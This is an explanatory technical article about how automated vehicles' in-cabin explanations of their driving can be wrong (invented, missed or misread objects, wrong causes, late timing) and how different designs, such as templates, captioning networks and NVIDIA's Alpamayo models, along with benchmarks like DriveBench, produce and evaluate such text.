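# Wrong explanations of driving behaviour shown to passengers: errors, grounding methods and effects on trust

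## What an in-car explanation claims and the ways it can be wrong

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself, with or without a person who has to supervise it. Examples include a robotaxi that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel and a private car that steers and brakes on the motorway while its owner watches the road. Some AVs display or speak short messages about what they are doing and why. Waymo (2019), the American robotaxi company, gives the example of a car that has stopped for longer than usual. The passenger can read "yielding to pedestrians" on the screen and find those pedestrians on a simplified picture of the scene.

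Self-driving software traditionally works in stages. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that errors accumulate at the interfaces between stages. End-to-end systems remove these interfaces by training a single neural network to go from sensor input to driving action. This makes them harder to interpret, because the network need not contain a list of objects that a person could read.

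Language models offer a way to describe what the software is doing. A vision-language model (VLM) takes text and images or video as input and produces text. Given a picture of a street and the question "what is ahead?", it answers with a sentence. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera input and produces both text and a planned path for the vehicle. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write a VLA as a = H(F(x)). The VLM, F, condenses the inputs x (camera images, instructions, the car's own speed) into an internal representation, and an "action head", H, converts that representation into the driving output a. The output is often a trajectory, a series of positions the car should reach at fixed future times.

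The Alpamayo family of driving models, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a current example. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the models output 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds and a written explanation of why the model chose the manoeuvre. An explanation that a VLA writes before or with its trajectory is its stated reasoning. Alpamayo runs in data centres, where developers use it to train smaller models for the car, so passengers would not normally hear its text. However, an NVIDIA demonstration plays the reasoning aloud during a ride to suggest how it might sound.

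*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), which predates these models, gave three reasons for wanting explanations: users will more readily accept a car they understand, they can better anticipate what it will do, and they can communicate their preferences to it. Lack of trust in how AVs make decisions also holds back adoption, according to *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025). Developers have a use for explanations too. NVIDIA promotes its reasoning text as a way to link what the model observed to the action it selected, so that engineers can criticise and validate the decision. An explanation that merely sounds right may win users' acceptance, as Kim and colleagues grant, but it is less help in predicting what the car will do, and it can send an engineer looking for a fault in the wrong place.

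A car's voice assistant may have no information about the car's driving. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces an assistant, built on Google's Gemini, that adjusts the air conditioning, recommends coffee shops and accepts requests to pull over. It operates independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data, so it would have no basis for answering a passenger who asked why the car had just braked.

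### Who reads the explanation

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes drivers who take part in the driving from passengers who have no responsibility for it. Only about half of the papers it covered specified whom their explanations were for. This is a gap because drivers and passengers can do different things with the same explanation.

A passenger cannot steer or brake, but an explanation can change how she feels about a sudden stop, whether she asks the car to pull over, and whether she books another ride. Wrong explanations can also change how much she trusts the car. She can compare an explanation with what she sees through the window. Kaufman and colleagues observe that basic driving knowledge may be enough to spot an error in a driving explanation, whereas it takes an expert to catch a mistaken medical one.

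A supervising driver must be ready to take over, so she can act on an explanation within seconds. "Slowing for a pedestrian" suggests that the car is handling the situation. If it is not, she may fail to brake when she should. A warning about a pedestrian who does not exist may make her brake hard with a lorry close behind.

An engineer usually reads the explanation afterwards, alongside the recorded sensor data and trajectory, and can replay the scene as often as needed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) contrasts lay users, who may be satisfied with a simple reason, with engineers, who need enough information to debug the system. An explanation that comes three seconds late may be useless to a supervising driver but still be good evidence in a time-stamped log. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*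 (2024) also includes people outside the car, such as pedestrians, traffic police and emergency crews, but they do not hear explanations spoken in the cabin.

### What can go wrong at a crossing

Suppose a car is driving along a two-lane city street at 36 km/h. A woman ahead steps off the right-hand kerb onto a marked crossing and walks across the car's lane. A sign just beyond the crossing lowers the speed limit. The car brakes for the woman, and a voice in the cabin says, "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing ahead."

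*A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), a study of how passengers judge explanations that reveal perception errors, adopts a definition of an explanation as information that someone presents intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. In a car, the outcome is the "what" (slowing down) and the reason is the "why" (a pedestrian is crossing ahead). This explanation makes several claims, any of which can be wrong on its own: the car is slowing, something is there, it is a pedestrian, she is moving across the road, she is in the car's way, her crossing made the car slow, and, as the present tense implies, all this is happening now.

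Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian at a crossing and the voice says "Slowing down because a pedestrian and a dog are crossing", but there is no dog. An invented object like this is the simplest form of hallucination, which is a statement about an object, event or property that the sensor data do not support. The reverse error is to miss an object that is there, as in "Slowing down, the crossing is clear." An explanation can also leave out the pedestrian without saying anything false, as in "Slowing down near a crossing". Whether that omission counts as an error depends on whether the passenger needed to know about the pedestrian.

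Both errors have counterparts in the vehicle's own perception. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) lists phantom perception, where the software registers a vehicle that does not exist, and missed detection, where it fails to register one that does. It distinguishes missed detection from a blind region, where the software receives nothing from a whole sector of the view. The difference matters for the wording of an explanation, because if a blind region covers the crossing, "the crossing is clear" states something the car had no way to check.

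Other errors misdescribe someone who really is there. The voice may give the woman the wrong class ("a cyclist is crossing"), the wrong state or motion ("a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb"), or the wrong lane or position ("a pedestrian is in the oncoming lane"). These errors matter because a cyclist would clear the lane sooner, a pedestrian who waits may not require a stop at all, and the lane determines whether she is in the car's way. General research on VLMs divides errors more finely. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists category, number, spatial position, size, state and colour among the attributes that a model can get wrong, and treats false relations between objects separately. *HalluScope* (2026) separates perception-level errors, such as misplacing a single object, from reasoning-level errors, such as misjudging how several objects lie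 relative to each other, which requires comparison. "In the car's lane" is a reasoning-level claim by this division, because it relates the woman to the lane markings and to the car. In a traffic example from *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model gets such a relation wrong by placing a car in front of a pedestrian when it is coming up behind.

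Usage of the word "hallucination" varies. Nascimento and colleagues apply it to missed detections, displaced positions and delays as well as to phantom perceptions, which for them include confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist. This broad usage suits their purpose of testing how false perceptions of any origin affect the car's driving. A narrower usage works better for explanations. In this usage, a hallucination has nothing in the sensor data behind it, while a misinterpretation gets the state, motion, position or importance of something real wrong. A passenger told about a hallucinated dog looks up and finds nothing, whereas one told about a cyclist who is actually a pedestrian at least knows where to look.

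An explanation can also give the wrong cause, as in "Slowing down because the speed limit drops ahead." The sign is there and the limit does drop, but the car braked for the woman. Only the causal claim is wrong, so a check that just compares the description with the camera image will pass this sentence.

A wrong action is a false "what", for instance "Changing lanes because a pedestrian is crossing ahead" when the car is staying in its lane and braking. Kaufman and colleagues showed people sentences with a wrong "why" and sentences with both parts wrong, but left out a wrong "what" with a right "why" because they thought it implausible that an AV would give a correct rationale for an incorrect action. That is a reasonable choice about what participants would believe, but the combination could still occur in a real car, where one component may write the text while another plans the path.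 The text could then describe the scene correctly and misreport the manoeuvre.

Last, an explanation can be true but come too late. The voice says "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing ahead" when the pedestrian has already reached the far pavement and the car is speeding up again. At 36 km/h a car covers ten metres every second, so even a short delay can leave the described scene behind. A passenger can't tell from the sentence whether the delay comes from perception, which means the car itself is acting on old information, or from writing and speaking the explanation, which means only the passenger is getting old information.

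### True of the world, of the software's belief, and of the cause

People can find almost all of these errors by comparing the explanation with the street. The exception is a wrong cause, because an explanation can describe the street correctly and still be wrong about why the car acted as it did.

A sentence is true of the world if it describes the street correctly. It is true of what the software believed if it matches the object, class, position and motion represented in the driving software's internal data at that moment. "Believed" is shorthand here, though *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people often explain an autonomous vehicle as an agent with goals and beliefs. A sentence is true of why the car acted if it names something that made the difference to the action, whether a woman in the street or only an entry in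 the data. The natural test is whether the car would have slowed in the same way without it. That test gives no clear answer when the woman and the speed limit sign would each have been enough, and in that case the explanation should mention both.

Philosophers draw a related distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons for which someone acts, and reasons that explain the action. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, so the supposed infidelity doesn't exist and can't favour the killing. The alleged infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing. The parallel with cars is loose, because something can be true without favouring an action (a real pedestrian walking along the pavement gives no reason to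 brake). Still, the example shows that an agent can act on something false, and that an accurate account of the action must then mention the false thing.

The same seven words, "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing", can pass and fail these standards in every combination of two:

| True of | False of | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The software's belief | The woman is crossing. The driving software missed her and slowed for the lower speed limit. |
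| The world | Why the car acted | The woman is crossing and the software registered her, but the car was already slowing for the speed limit and did not brake any harder for her. |
| The software's belief | The world | The crossing is empty. The software took a reflection for a pedestrian and braked. |
| The software's belief | Why the car acted | The crossing is empty. The software registered a reflection as a pedestrian, gave it too little weight to matter, and slowed for the speed limit. |
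| Why the car acted | The world | The woman is standing at the kerb. The software registered her as walking into the road and braked for that. |
| Why the car acted | The software's belief | The woman is crossing. The software registered an unidentified obstacle, not a pedestrian, and braked for it. |

The most dangerous of these errors is an explanation that mentions a woman the driving software has not detected. This can happen when a separate VLM generates the explanation from the camera image. A passenger who looks at the street will see that the description is correct, but it doesn't show what the software has detected, which is what a supervising driver needs to know. The driver will naturally conclude that the car has noticed the woman, and so the driver may not brake.

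When a reflection makes the car brake at an empty crossing, a passenger who can see the crossing will consider the explanation wrong. For an engineer, the same explanation is an accurate report of a perception fault, and a filter that changed it to match the street would hide that fault.

The cause is the hardest of the three to get right. Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify the behaviour afterwards. Their own training sentences came from people who watched driving videos and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. They acknowledge that these are often observers' rationalizations, and no one could give them a neural network's real reasons. Newer language models do not remove the difficulty. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) argue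 that a model justifying its own answer produces a string of probable words without explicit control over how it reached the answer, so nothing guarantees that the justification is the true reason. Likewise, a VLA's stated reasons may not determine its trajectory.

Checking gets harder in the same order. A passenger can test a sentence against the world by looking out of the window. Testing it against what the software detected requires the recorded object data, which an end-to-end network may not hold in readable form. Testing the cause requires an intervention, such as removing the woman from the camera images and running the software again to see whether the car still slows.

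## How the sentence is produced

Four designs can produce a sentence such as "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing ahead." A program can fill a fixed sentence pattern with data from the driving software. A captioning model trained on people's descriptions of other drives can describe the camera video. A VLA can write its reasoning and then plan a trajectory. A separate model can answer questions about the recorded video afterwards. *OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes systems in which a VLM only adds captions or answers to the driving software from those in which it chooses the manoeuvre or produces the trajectory itself. The design affects which errors are possible, because a text generator can report reliably only on information it receives.

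| Route | What the text generator receives | What it does not receive | Errors the design permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Detected objects, traffic lights, the car's action | Anything the detector missed | Wrong class or position copied from perception, omissions, wrong choice of cause |
| Captioning model | Camera video, sometimes the controller's output | A list of detected objects, the controller's reasons | Invented objects, misread scenes, plausible but wrong causes |
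| VLA | Camera video, the car's recent motion, commands | The final trajectory, which comes after the text; in Alpamayo, also lidar and radar | The captioning model's errors, plus text that contradicts the trajectory |
| Answers after the event | Recorded video and a question | Usually the object list and planner data | The captioning model's errors, plus hindsight and false premises in the question |

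### Templates filled from detections

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, built a template system for a study in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system uses a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the car's action from a description of its surroundings. They trained the tree on driving data they had annotated in an earlier project. When the prediction is right, the program traces the tests that led to it, scores how much each attribute mattered, and inserts those scoring above a threshold into a sentence template, producing explanations such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." When the prediction is wrong, the program uses fixed rules and the simulator's own record of the scene instead.

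At the crossing, the detections would include a pedestrian, her motion and her lane, and the program would output something like "Stopping because pedestrian is crossing my lane." The program can't mention a dog unless the detector has reported one, but it does repeat the detector's mistakes. Omeiza and colleagues deliberately introduced a 5% error into perception, which made one of 22 explanations wrong: the voice announced a van where there was a car. Another version of their system called all cars, vans and bicycles "vehicle", so the same perception error would have produced a true sentence. Vaguer wording can therefore reduce false explanations without improving what the car detects.

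A template can also give the wrong cause, because the tree that predicts the car's action is separate from the system that plans the driving, and both can output "stop" for different reasons. The fallback is also less useful outside a simulator. A real car could compare the tree's prediction with its own action, but the rules would then have to use the car's fallible detections, since no perfect record of the street exists. Omeiza and colleagues also edited some of the sentences and corrected their timing, so their study doesn't show how well timed automatic explanations would be.

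### Captions learned from human descriptions

Templates need a readable list of objects and a pattern for each type of event. Kim and colleagues instead trained a neural network to write the whole sentence from video, several years before VLMs became common in driving research. Annotators familiar with US driving rules wrote the training sentences from dashcam videos. They had to imagine being a driving instructor, mark when each action began and ended, and type the action and its justification into separate boxes. The dataset, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), contains 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each and more than 26,000 annotated actions.

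The system has a controller and a text network. The controller takes the four latest frames, shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels, and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. It assigns each region of the image an attention weight. The weights add up to one, and a region with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the prediction. The text network receives video features and the two predictions, and generates the description and the justification word by word.

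Kim and colleagues wanted the text to refer to the parts of the scene that had influenced the controller. With "strong alignment", the text network uses the controller's attention weights directly. With "weak alignment", it has its own weights, but training penalises the distance between the two sets:

Σ αᶜ (log αᶜ − log αʲ)

Here αᶜ is the controller's weight for a region, αʲ is the text network's weight for the same region, and the sum runs over all regions and time steps. For comparison, the group trained a version without this penalty and classified its sentences as rationalizations.

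Alignment makes a sentence less likely to cite a region the controller ignored, but the sentence can still be wrong about a region the controller used. If the woman and the speed limit sign fall within the same patch of the image, the controller may have reacted to one while the text network mentions the other. Alignment generally brought the sentences closer to those the annotators wrote, but the annotators were explaining a human driver's behaviour, not the controller's.

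The training objective adds to this problem by raising the probability of each word the annotator wrote, given the video and the words before it. If most stopped cars in the training videos are waiting at red lights, "because the light is red" is a good guess whenever the car stops, and a network can do well in most clips without detecting a light. Such a network will produce the same sentence just as fluently when the car has stopped for something else.

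### Why word overlap rewards plausible text

Researchers often score such sentences by comparing them with a human-written reference. The most common measures in driving research are BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, according to *LingoQA* (2023), a question-answering benchmark from Wayve, which makes the LINGO driving models. All three rely heavily on n-grams, which are single words or short runs of words. BLEU calculates precision, the share of n-grams in the new sentence that also occur in the reference. METEOR combines precision with recall, the share of the reference that the new sentence covers.

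Take "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing ahead" as the reference, and compare two candidates:

- "Slowing down because someone steps out just ahead."
- "Slowing down because the speed limit drops ahead."

Each sentence has eight words. Each candidate shares four of them with the reference ("slowing", "down", "because" and "ahead"), along with two of its seven word pairs and one of its six triples. The two candidates therefore have the same precision and recall on exact words, although only the first gives the right cause. A candidate that replaces the pedestrian with an invented cyclist, "Slowing down because a cyclist is crossing ahead", shares seven of the eight words and scores much higher than the correct paraphrase.

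*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the first Alpamayo model, rejects all three measures for its own labels because they capture only shallow similarity. LingoQA's alternative is Lingo-Judge, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct by comparing it with human answers and keeping the best match. It would probably mark down the speed limit sentence, which differs in meaning from the reference. However, Lingo-Judge receives no video, so if a human answer is wrong, an answer that repeats the mistake will score well.

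### A VLA that writes before it plans

For a VLA, let x be the input (camera images, the car's recent motion and any command), c the text and a the action, here a trajectory. The model samples the text first and the action second:

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x)

Alpamayo uses two connected networks for these steps. A VLM writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on x and the tokens before it. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and refines it over about ten steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures, from which the software calculates the car's future positions. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert has access to all the stored results from the matching layer of the VLM. Those results cover the images and the car's motion as well as the text.

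Because the text comes first, it can influence the trajectory, but the design does not force it to, since the second step also uses x. Training could produce a model in which p(a | c, x) = p(a | x), meaning that the action expert plans from the images alone, without using the text. The text and the trajectory would still agree at the crossing, where the model would write that it is yielding to a pedestrian and would brake, because both networks use the images that show the woman.

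The formula can't rule this out, because p(c | x) p(a | c, x) equals p(a | x) p(c | a, x) by the chain rule of probability. A model that chose the trajectory first and described it afterwards could therefore produce exactly the same pairs of text and trajectory. Hiding the images from the action expert would force the action to depend on the text, but the text would then have to give the woman's position and speed precisely enough to steer by, which "a pedestrian is crossing ahead" does not. Finding out whether a model with access to both the images and the text uses the text takes an experiment, such as changing the text and checking whether the trajectory changes.

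When a model describes a scene before acting, the text may look like reasoning even though a separate planner or action head produced the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, treats this as the core risk of such models. Alpamayo's training leaves room for a mismatch between text and action. The VLM learns to continue its text with a trajectory encoded as 128 tokens, but when the model is running, the action expert supplies the trajectory instead. The developers also block the action expert's training signal from reaching the VLM. Any agreement the VLM has learned between its text and its own trajectory tokens may therefore carry over only partly to the path the car would follow.

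The camera input also limits the text. According to the model card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the model receives four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, and 1.6 seconds of the car's own motion. The software reduces each image from 1080 by 1920 pixels to 320 by 576, so a distant pedestrian 34 pixels tall in the original shrinks to about ten. The output can still be quite specific. One of NVIDIA's examples (2026) for the later Alpamayo 1.5 begins "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones".

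Generating text slows a driving model down. In the tests reported in *Alpamayo-R1*, the model took 99 milliseconds per decision and spent 70 of them generating about 40 tokens of text. A version that only planned a trajectory took 29 milliseconds. Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) skip the text for this reason. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on questions and answers about driving, but when it drives it outputs the trajectory directly, so there is no stated reasoning to show a passenger.

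### How NVIDIA made the chain-of-causation labels

NVIDIA calls Alpamayo's stated reasoning a "chain of causation". *Alpamayo-R1* identifies three faults in the training text of earlier driving datasets. Some of it was vague, advising caution without specifying a manoeuvre. Some cited background, such as sunny weather or a wide road, that had no direct effect on the driving. Some gave causes that were still in the future, because the annotators had watched the whole clip, and a model trained on such examples learns to cite things it cannot see.

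To prevent vagueness, annotators had to choose from a list of 15 driving decisions, such as "yield" or "lane change", with at most one for speed and one for steering. To exclude background details, they could include only factors that directly influenced the decision and had to prefer the most immediate one. For example, if a car is second in the queue at a red light, the label should mention the stopped car in front.

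Keeping later events out of the explanations took more work. Annotators labelled each clip at a "keyframe", typically half a second before the car changed its behaviour. They first studied the two seconds before the keyframe and listed the relevant objects, signs and signals. Then they watched the next six seconds, identified the decision and wrote a sentence that cited only the factors already on their list, plus any route or traffic-rule information. A second annotator checked each label, and experienced auditors also reviewed 10 to 20% of them.

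For the car at the crossing, the keyframe would fall about five metres before the car starts to brake. The annotator would list a pedestrian who is crossing in the car's path, see from the later video that the car slowed, choose "yield" and write that the car yields to the pedestrian. She would leave out the speed limit sign if she thought it had made no difference.

Automatic labelling produced most of the labels. Rules detected changes in the recorded motion, such as a switch from steady speed to gentle braking, and marked them as keyframes. A VLM such as OpenAI's GPT-5 then received the video, the trajectory and the detected manoeuvres and wrote the label. Humans verified roughly a tenth of the labels, and NVIDIA's researchers considered these labels essential for further training and for evaluation.

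GPT-5 also graded the labels, using true-or-false questions about the decision, the causal factors and the link between them. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships than free-form text, and GPT-5's verdicts matched human evaluators' verdicts 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels became more specific and coherent, but weaker evidence that they give the real causes, because GPT-5 and the human evaluators were inferring the driver's reasons as observers, as the BDD-X annotators had done. If the driver at the crossing had slowed for the sign, a label that gives the woman as the cause could still pass every check.

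The released model may also bring back part of the problem that the keyframes were meant to solve. Annotators could cite anything from the previous two seconds, but Alpamayo 1 receives only 0.4 seconds of images. If its training labels used the full two seconds, some will mention things missing from the model's images, such as a pedestrian who disappeared behind a van before the first frame.

### Which Alpamayo models had reinforcement learning

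*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained to imitate these labels may invent causes or contradict its own planned trajectory, and adds reinforcement learning (RL) to reduce both problems. During RL, the model generates several outputs for the same scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores measure the quality of the reasoning, its agreement with the trajectory, and the safety and smoothness of the motion.

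Another AI model graded the text's reasoning quality from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. When the researchers rewarded only this grade, it rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the score for agreement between text and trajectory fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Rewarding agreement as well raised that score to 0.85. Text can therefore become more like a good reference explanation while describing less accurately what the car will do.

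These figures come from an experimental model with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network), but NVIDIA's pages make it easy to attribute them to the wrong release. NVIDIA's overview of the Alpamayo family describes RL as a training stage without making an exception for the first release. But according to the code repository for *Alpamayo 1*, the released 10-billion-parameter model was trained without RL. The overview also lists 3 million chain-of-causation labels for Alpamayo 1, while the model card lists 700,000.

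Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026 and was trained with RL, as NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) and the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), both confirm. The card repeats the small model's improvements of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency, followed by a leftover note to update the number once a 10-billion-parameter model exists, so these percentages don't measure Alpamayo 1.5. The card for the 34-billion-parameter successor, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), does not mention RL, but an NVIDIA developer article describes the model as post-trained with it. The released Alpamayo 1 learned only by imitation, so results from testing it may not hold for its successors.

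### Answers after the event

A passenger may also ask later why the car braked. A question-answering model receives the recorded video x and the question q, and produces an answer y ~ p(y | x, q). It learns from questions and answers about other driving clips. The model receives neither the trajectory nor the computation that led to it, so it has to infer the reason from the scene, much as a captioning model does.

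This holds even when the same model can both drive and answer questions, because the answer comes from a separate run. In NVIDIA's notebooks for Alpamayo 2 Super, planning uses the front telephoto camera but not the rear one, while question answering does the reverse. A distant pedestrian who is clear only in the front telephoto image could therefore affect the trajectory but be missing from the answer.

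Alpamayo 2 Super scored 79.2 on LingoQA, the highest of the 37 models NVIDIA evaluated, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 74.2. Lingo-Judge scores answers about a video by how well they match people's answers, so a high score doesn't establish that a model can identify why a driving system acted as it did. The training data for Alpamayo 1.5 also included material from LingoQA, which will have helped it learn what kind of answer scores well.

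Answering questions afterwards brings back the hindsight problem that the keyframes addressed. If the recording continues past the braking, the model can cite a pedestrian who came into view only after the car had begun to slow. A question such as "Why did we stop for the dog?" can also mislead the model into citing a dog. However, the model has more time than one that explains each decision as the car drives, and its developers could give it the logged detections and trajectory along with the video. It could then check whether the software had detected the pedestrian before the car braked, though it would still have to infer whether the pedestrian was the reason.

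## Invented, missed and misread objects

A VLM can fill in words from language priors, the expectations it learned from patterns in its training text, much as a captioning network can guess a red light whenever the car stops. Pedestrians and crossings often appear together in text, so "pedestrian" is a likely word when the image shows a crossing, even if the object beside it is a litter bin.

A model can also fail to use visual information it has. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) summarises research that found VLMs are much worse at classifying images and estimating depth than their own visual encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model.

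In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) found signs of language priors in six small open models. All six answered questions about driving in bad weather more accurately for night scenes than for clear days, although clear-day images are easier to read. This is probably because the right answer to a question such as whether to switch on the headlights is usually "yes" at night. The smallest model, Moondream 2B, got 80.2% right at night and 36.6% on clear days. When asked for evidence, the models often backed wrong answers with general safety advice, or with wet roads and blocked views that were not in the image.

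### What the camera leaves out

Priors have more room to mislead when the image contains little evidence. One reason for that is distance. For a camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, an object of height H at distance Z has this height in the image:

h = fH / Z

Doubling a pedestrian's distance halves her height in the image. When she is only ten pixels tall, as in the earlier example of Alpamayo's reduced images, she is hard to tell apart from a post, and misjudging her height by one pixel shifts the estimated distance by about 10%. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres also looks exactly as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres, so the model needs other cues to judge distance, such as the point where the feet meet the road. It needs the same cues to determine which lane someone is in, and a parked car can easily hide those cues.

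Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, measured how often driving models mention the one important object in a scene. They tested Alpamayo R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and an older VLA called ORION in the CARLA simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a red traffic light 24% of the time from more than 20 metres away, 51% between 10 and 20 metres, and 89% closer than that. For a pedestrian in the car's lane, the figures at the same distances were 76%, 76% and 86%. ORION mentioned that pedestrian only 25% of the time at medium range. Some omissions seem to reflect an object's low relevance rather than a failure to detect it, since both Alpamayo models mentioned stopped cars less often once it was clear that the cars were not in the way.

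In scenes with a pedestrian, ORION's text contained hallucinations 60 to 72% of the time, compared with 3 to 21% for the Alpamayo models. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5's explanations mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. These tests used simulated images, which probably make the Alpamayo models look worse than they would on a real street, because NVIDIA trained both on real driving. But a separate evaluation found about a third of 150 Alpamayo 1.5 explanations unreliable, mostly because nothing in the scene supported them.

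Hallucination rates depend on what researchers count. *VLADriveBench* counts texts that contain an invention. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) divides the number of invented objects by the number of distinct objects in the scene and the model's list combined. If the scene contains a woman, a car and a sign, and the model lists a woman, a car and a dog, the ratio is one in four. *VLADriveBench* would count the same text as one hallucination.

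Motion is hard to judge from a single frame, which shows where a pedestrian is but not where she is going. A woman with one foot on the road could be stepping out or stepping back. Turn signals can help with cars, but they are small, and they blink, so a frame may catch them unlit. Bad weather hides all kinds of evidence. Human drivers in fog usually notice that they can't see, but a VLM may keep describing the road as if the view were clear.

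### DriveBench: the same questions with a clear, damaged or missing image

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a benchmark called DriveBench to test whether driving answers depend on the image. It has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about perception (what is there and how it is moving), prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. Each of 12 VLMs answered under 17 conditions: with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption, and with a black image that left only the text of the question. The corruptions cover five kinds of trouble:

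- weather and light: brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain
- obstructions: water splashes and objects on the lens
- sensor failures: a crashed camera, lost frames and saturated colours
- blur from motion or zoom
- transmission faults: bit errors, reduced colour and video compression

GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers for correctness, coherence and whether the explanation matched the answer. Each table cell gives the score with clean images, the average score over the corruptions, and the score with no image. Higher scores are better.

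| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 47.7 / 38.3 / – | – | – | 69.5 / 54.1 / – |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23.2 / 23.0 / 22.3 | 22.0 / 17.5 / 14.6 | 29.2 / 31.5 / 32.5 | 13.6 / 13.6 / 14.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 23.4 / 23.4 / 22.4 | 37.0 / 37.8 / 24.0 | 34.3 / 35.0 / 38.9 | 33.0 / 32.4 / 32.8 |
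| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24.2 / 19.6 / 13.9 | 35.1 / 35.9 / 28.4 | 45.3 / 44.4 / 27.6 | 48.2 / 39.4 / 11.9 |
| InternVL2 8B | 32.4 / 32.7 / 33.6 | 45.5 / 37.9 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 55.3 / 34.6 | 54.6 / 40.8 / 20.1 |
| Phi-3 | 22.9 / 23.9 / 28.3 | 40.1 / 37.3 / 22.6 | 60.0 / 61.3 / 46.9 | 45.2 / 44.6 / 28.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 / 28.3 | 45.1 / 38.2 / 4.9 | 31.9 / 28.4 / 46.3 | 37.9 / 49.1 / 39.2 |
| Oryx 7B | 17.0 / 16.0 / 18.5 | 48.1 / 46.6 / 12.8 | 53.6 / 55.8 / 48.3 | 33.9 / 33.8 / 23.9 |
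| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29.0 / 27.9 / 35.2 | 37.9 / 39.6 / 37.8 | 57.0 / 54.8 / 41.7 | 49.1 / 47.7 / 54.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
| DriveLM 7B (driving) | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |
| Dolphins 7B (driving) | 9.6 / 10.8 / 11.0 | 32.7 / 29.9 / 40.0 | 52.9 / 53.8 / 61.0 | 8.8 / 8.3 / 11.9 |

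When images were corrupted, for example by fog or splashes, human participants' scores on behaviour fell by 15 points and GPT-4o's by about one. The scores without any image suggest that GPT-4o's small drop was not due to an ability to see through the corruption. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model scored higher with no image than with a clean one. Xie and colleagues describe the clean-image and no-image scores as closely aligned. This is right for GPT-4o but too strong for the whole table, because six of the 48 scores fell by more than half without an image, including Qwen2-VL 72B's score for prediction.

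Accuracy on multiple-choice questions follows a similar pattern. On perception questions, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with clean images and 59.5% without images, while Qwen2-VL 72B dropped from 60.0% to 23.5%. Humans got 93.3% with clean images.

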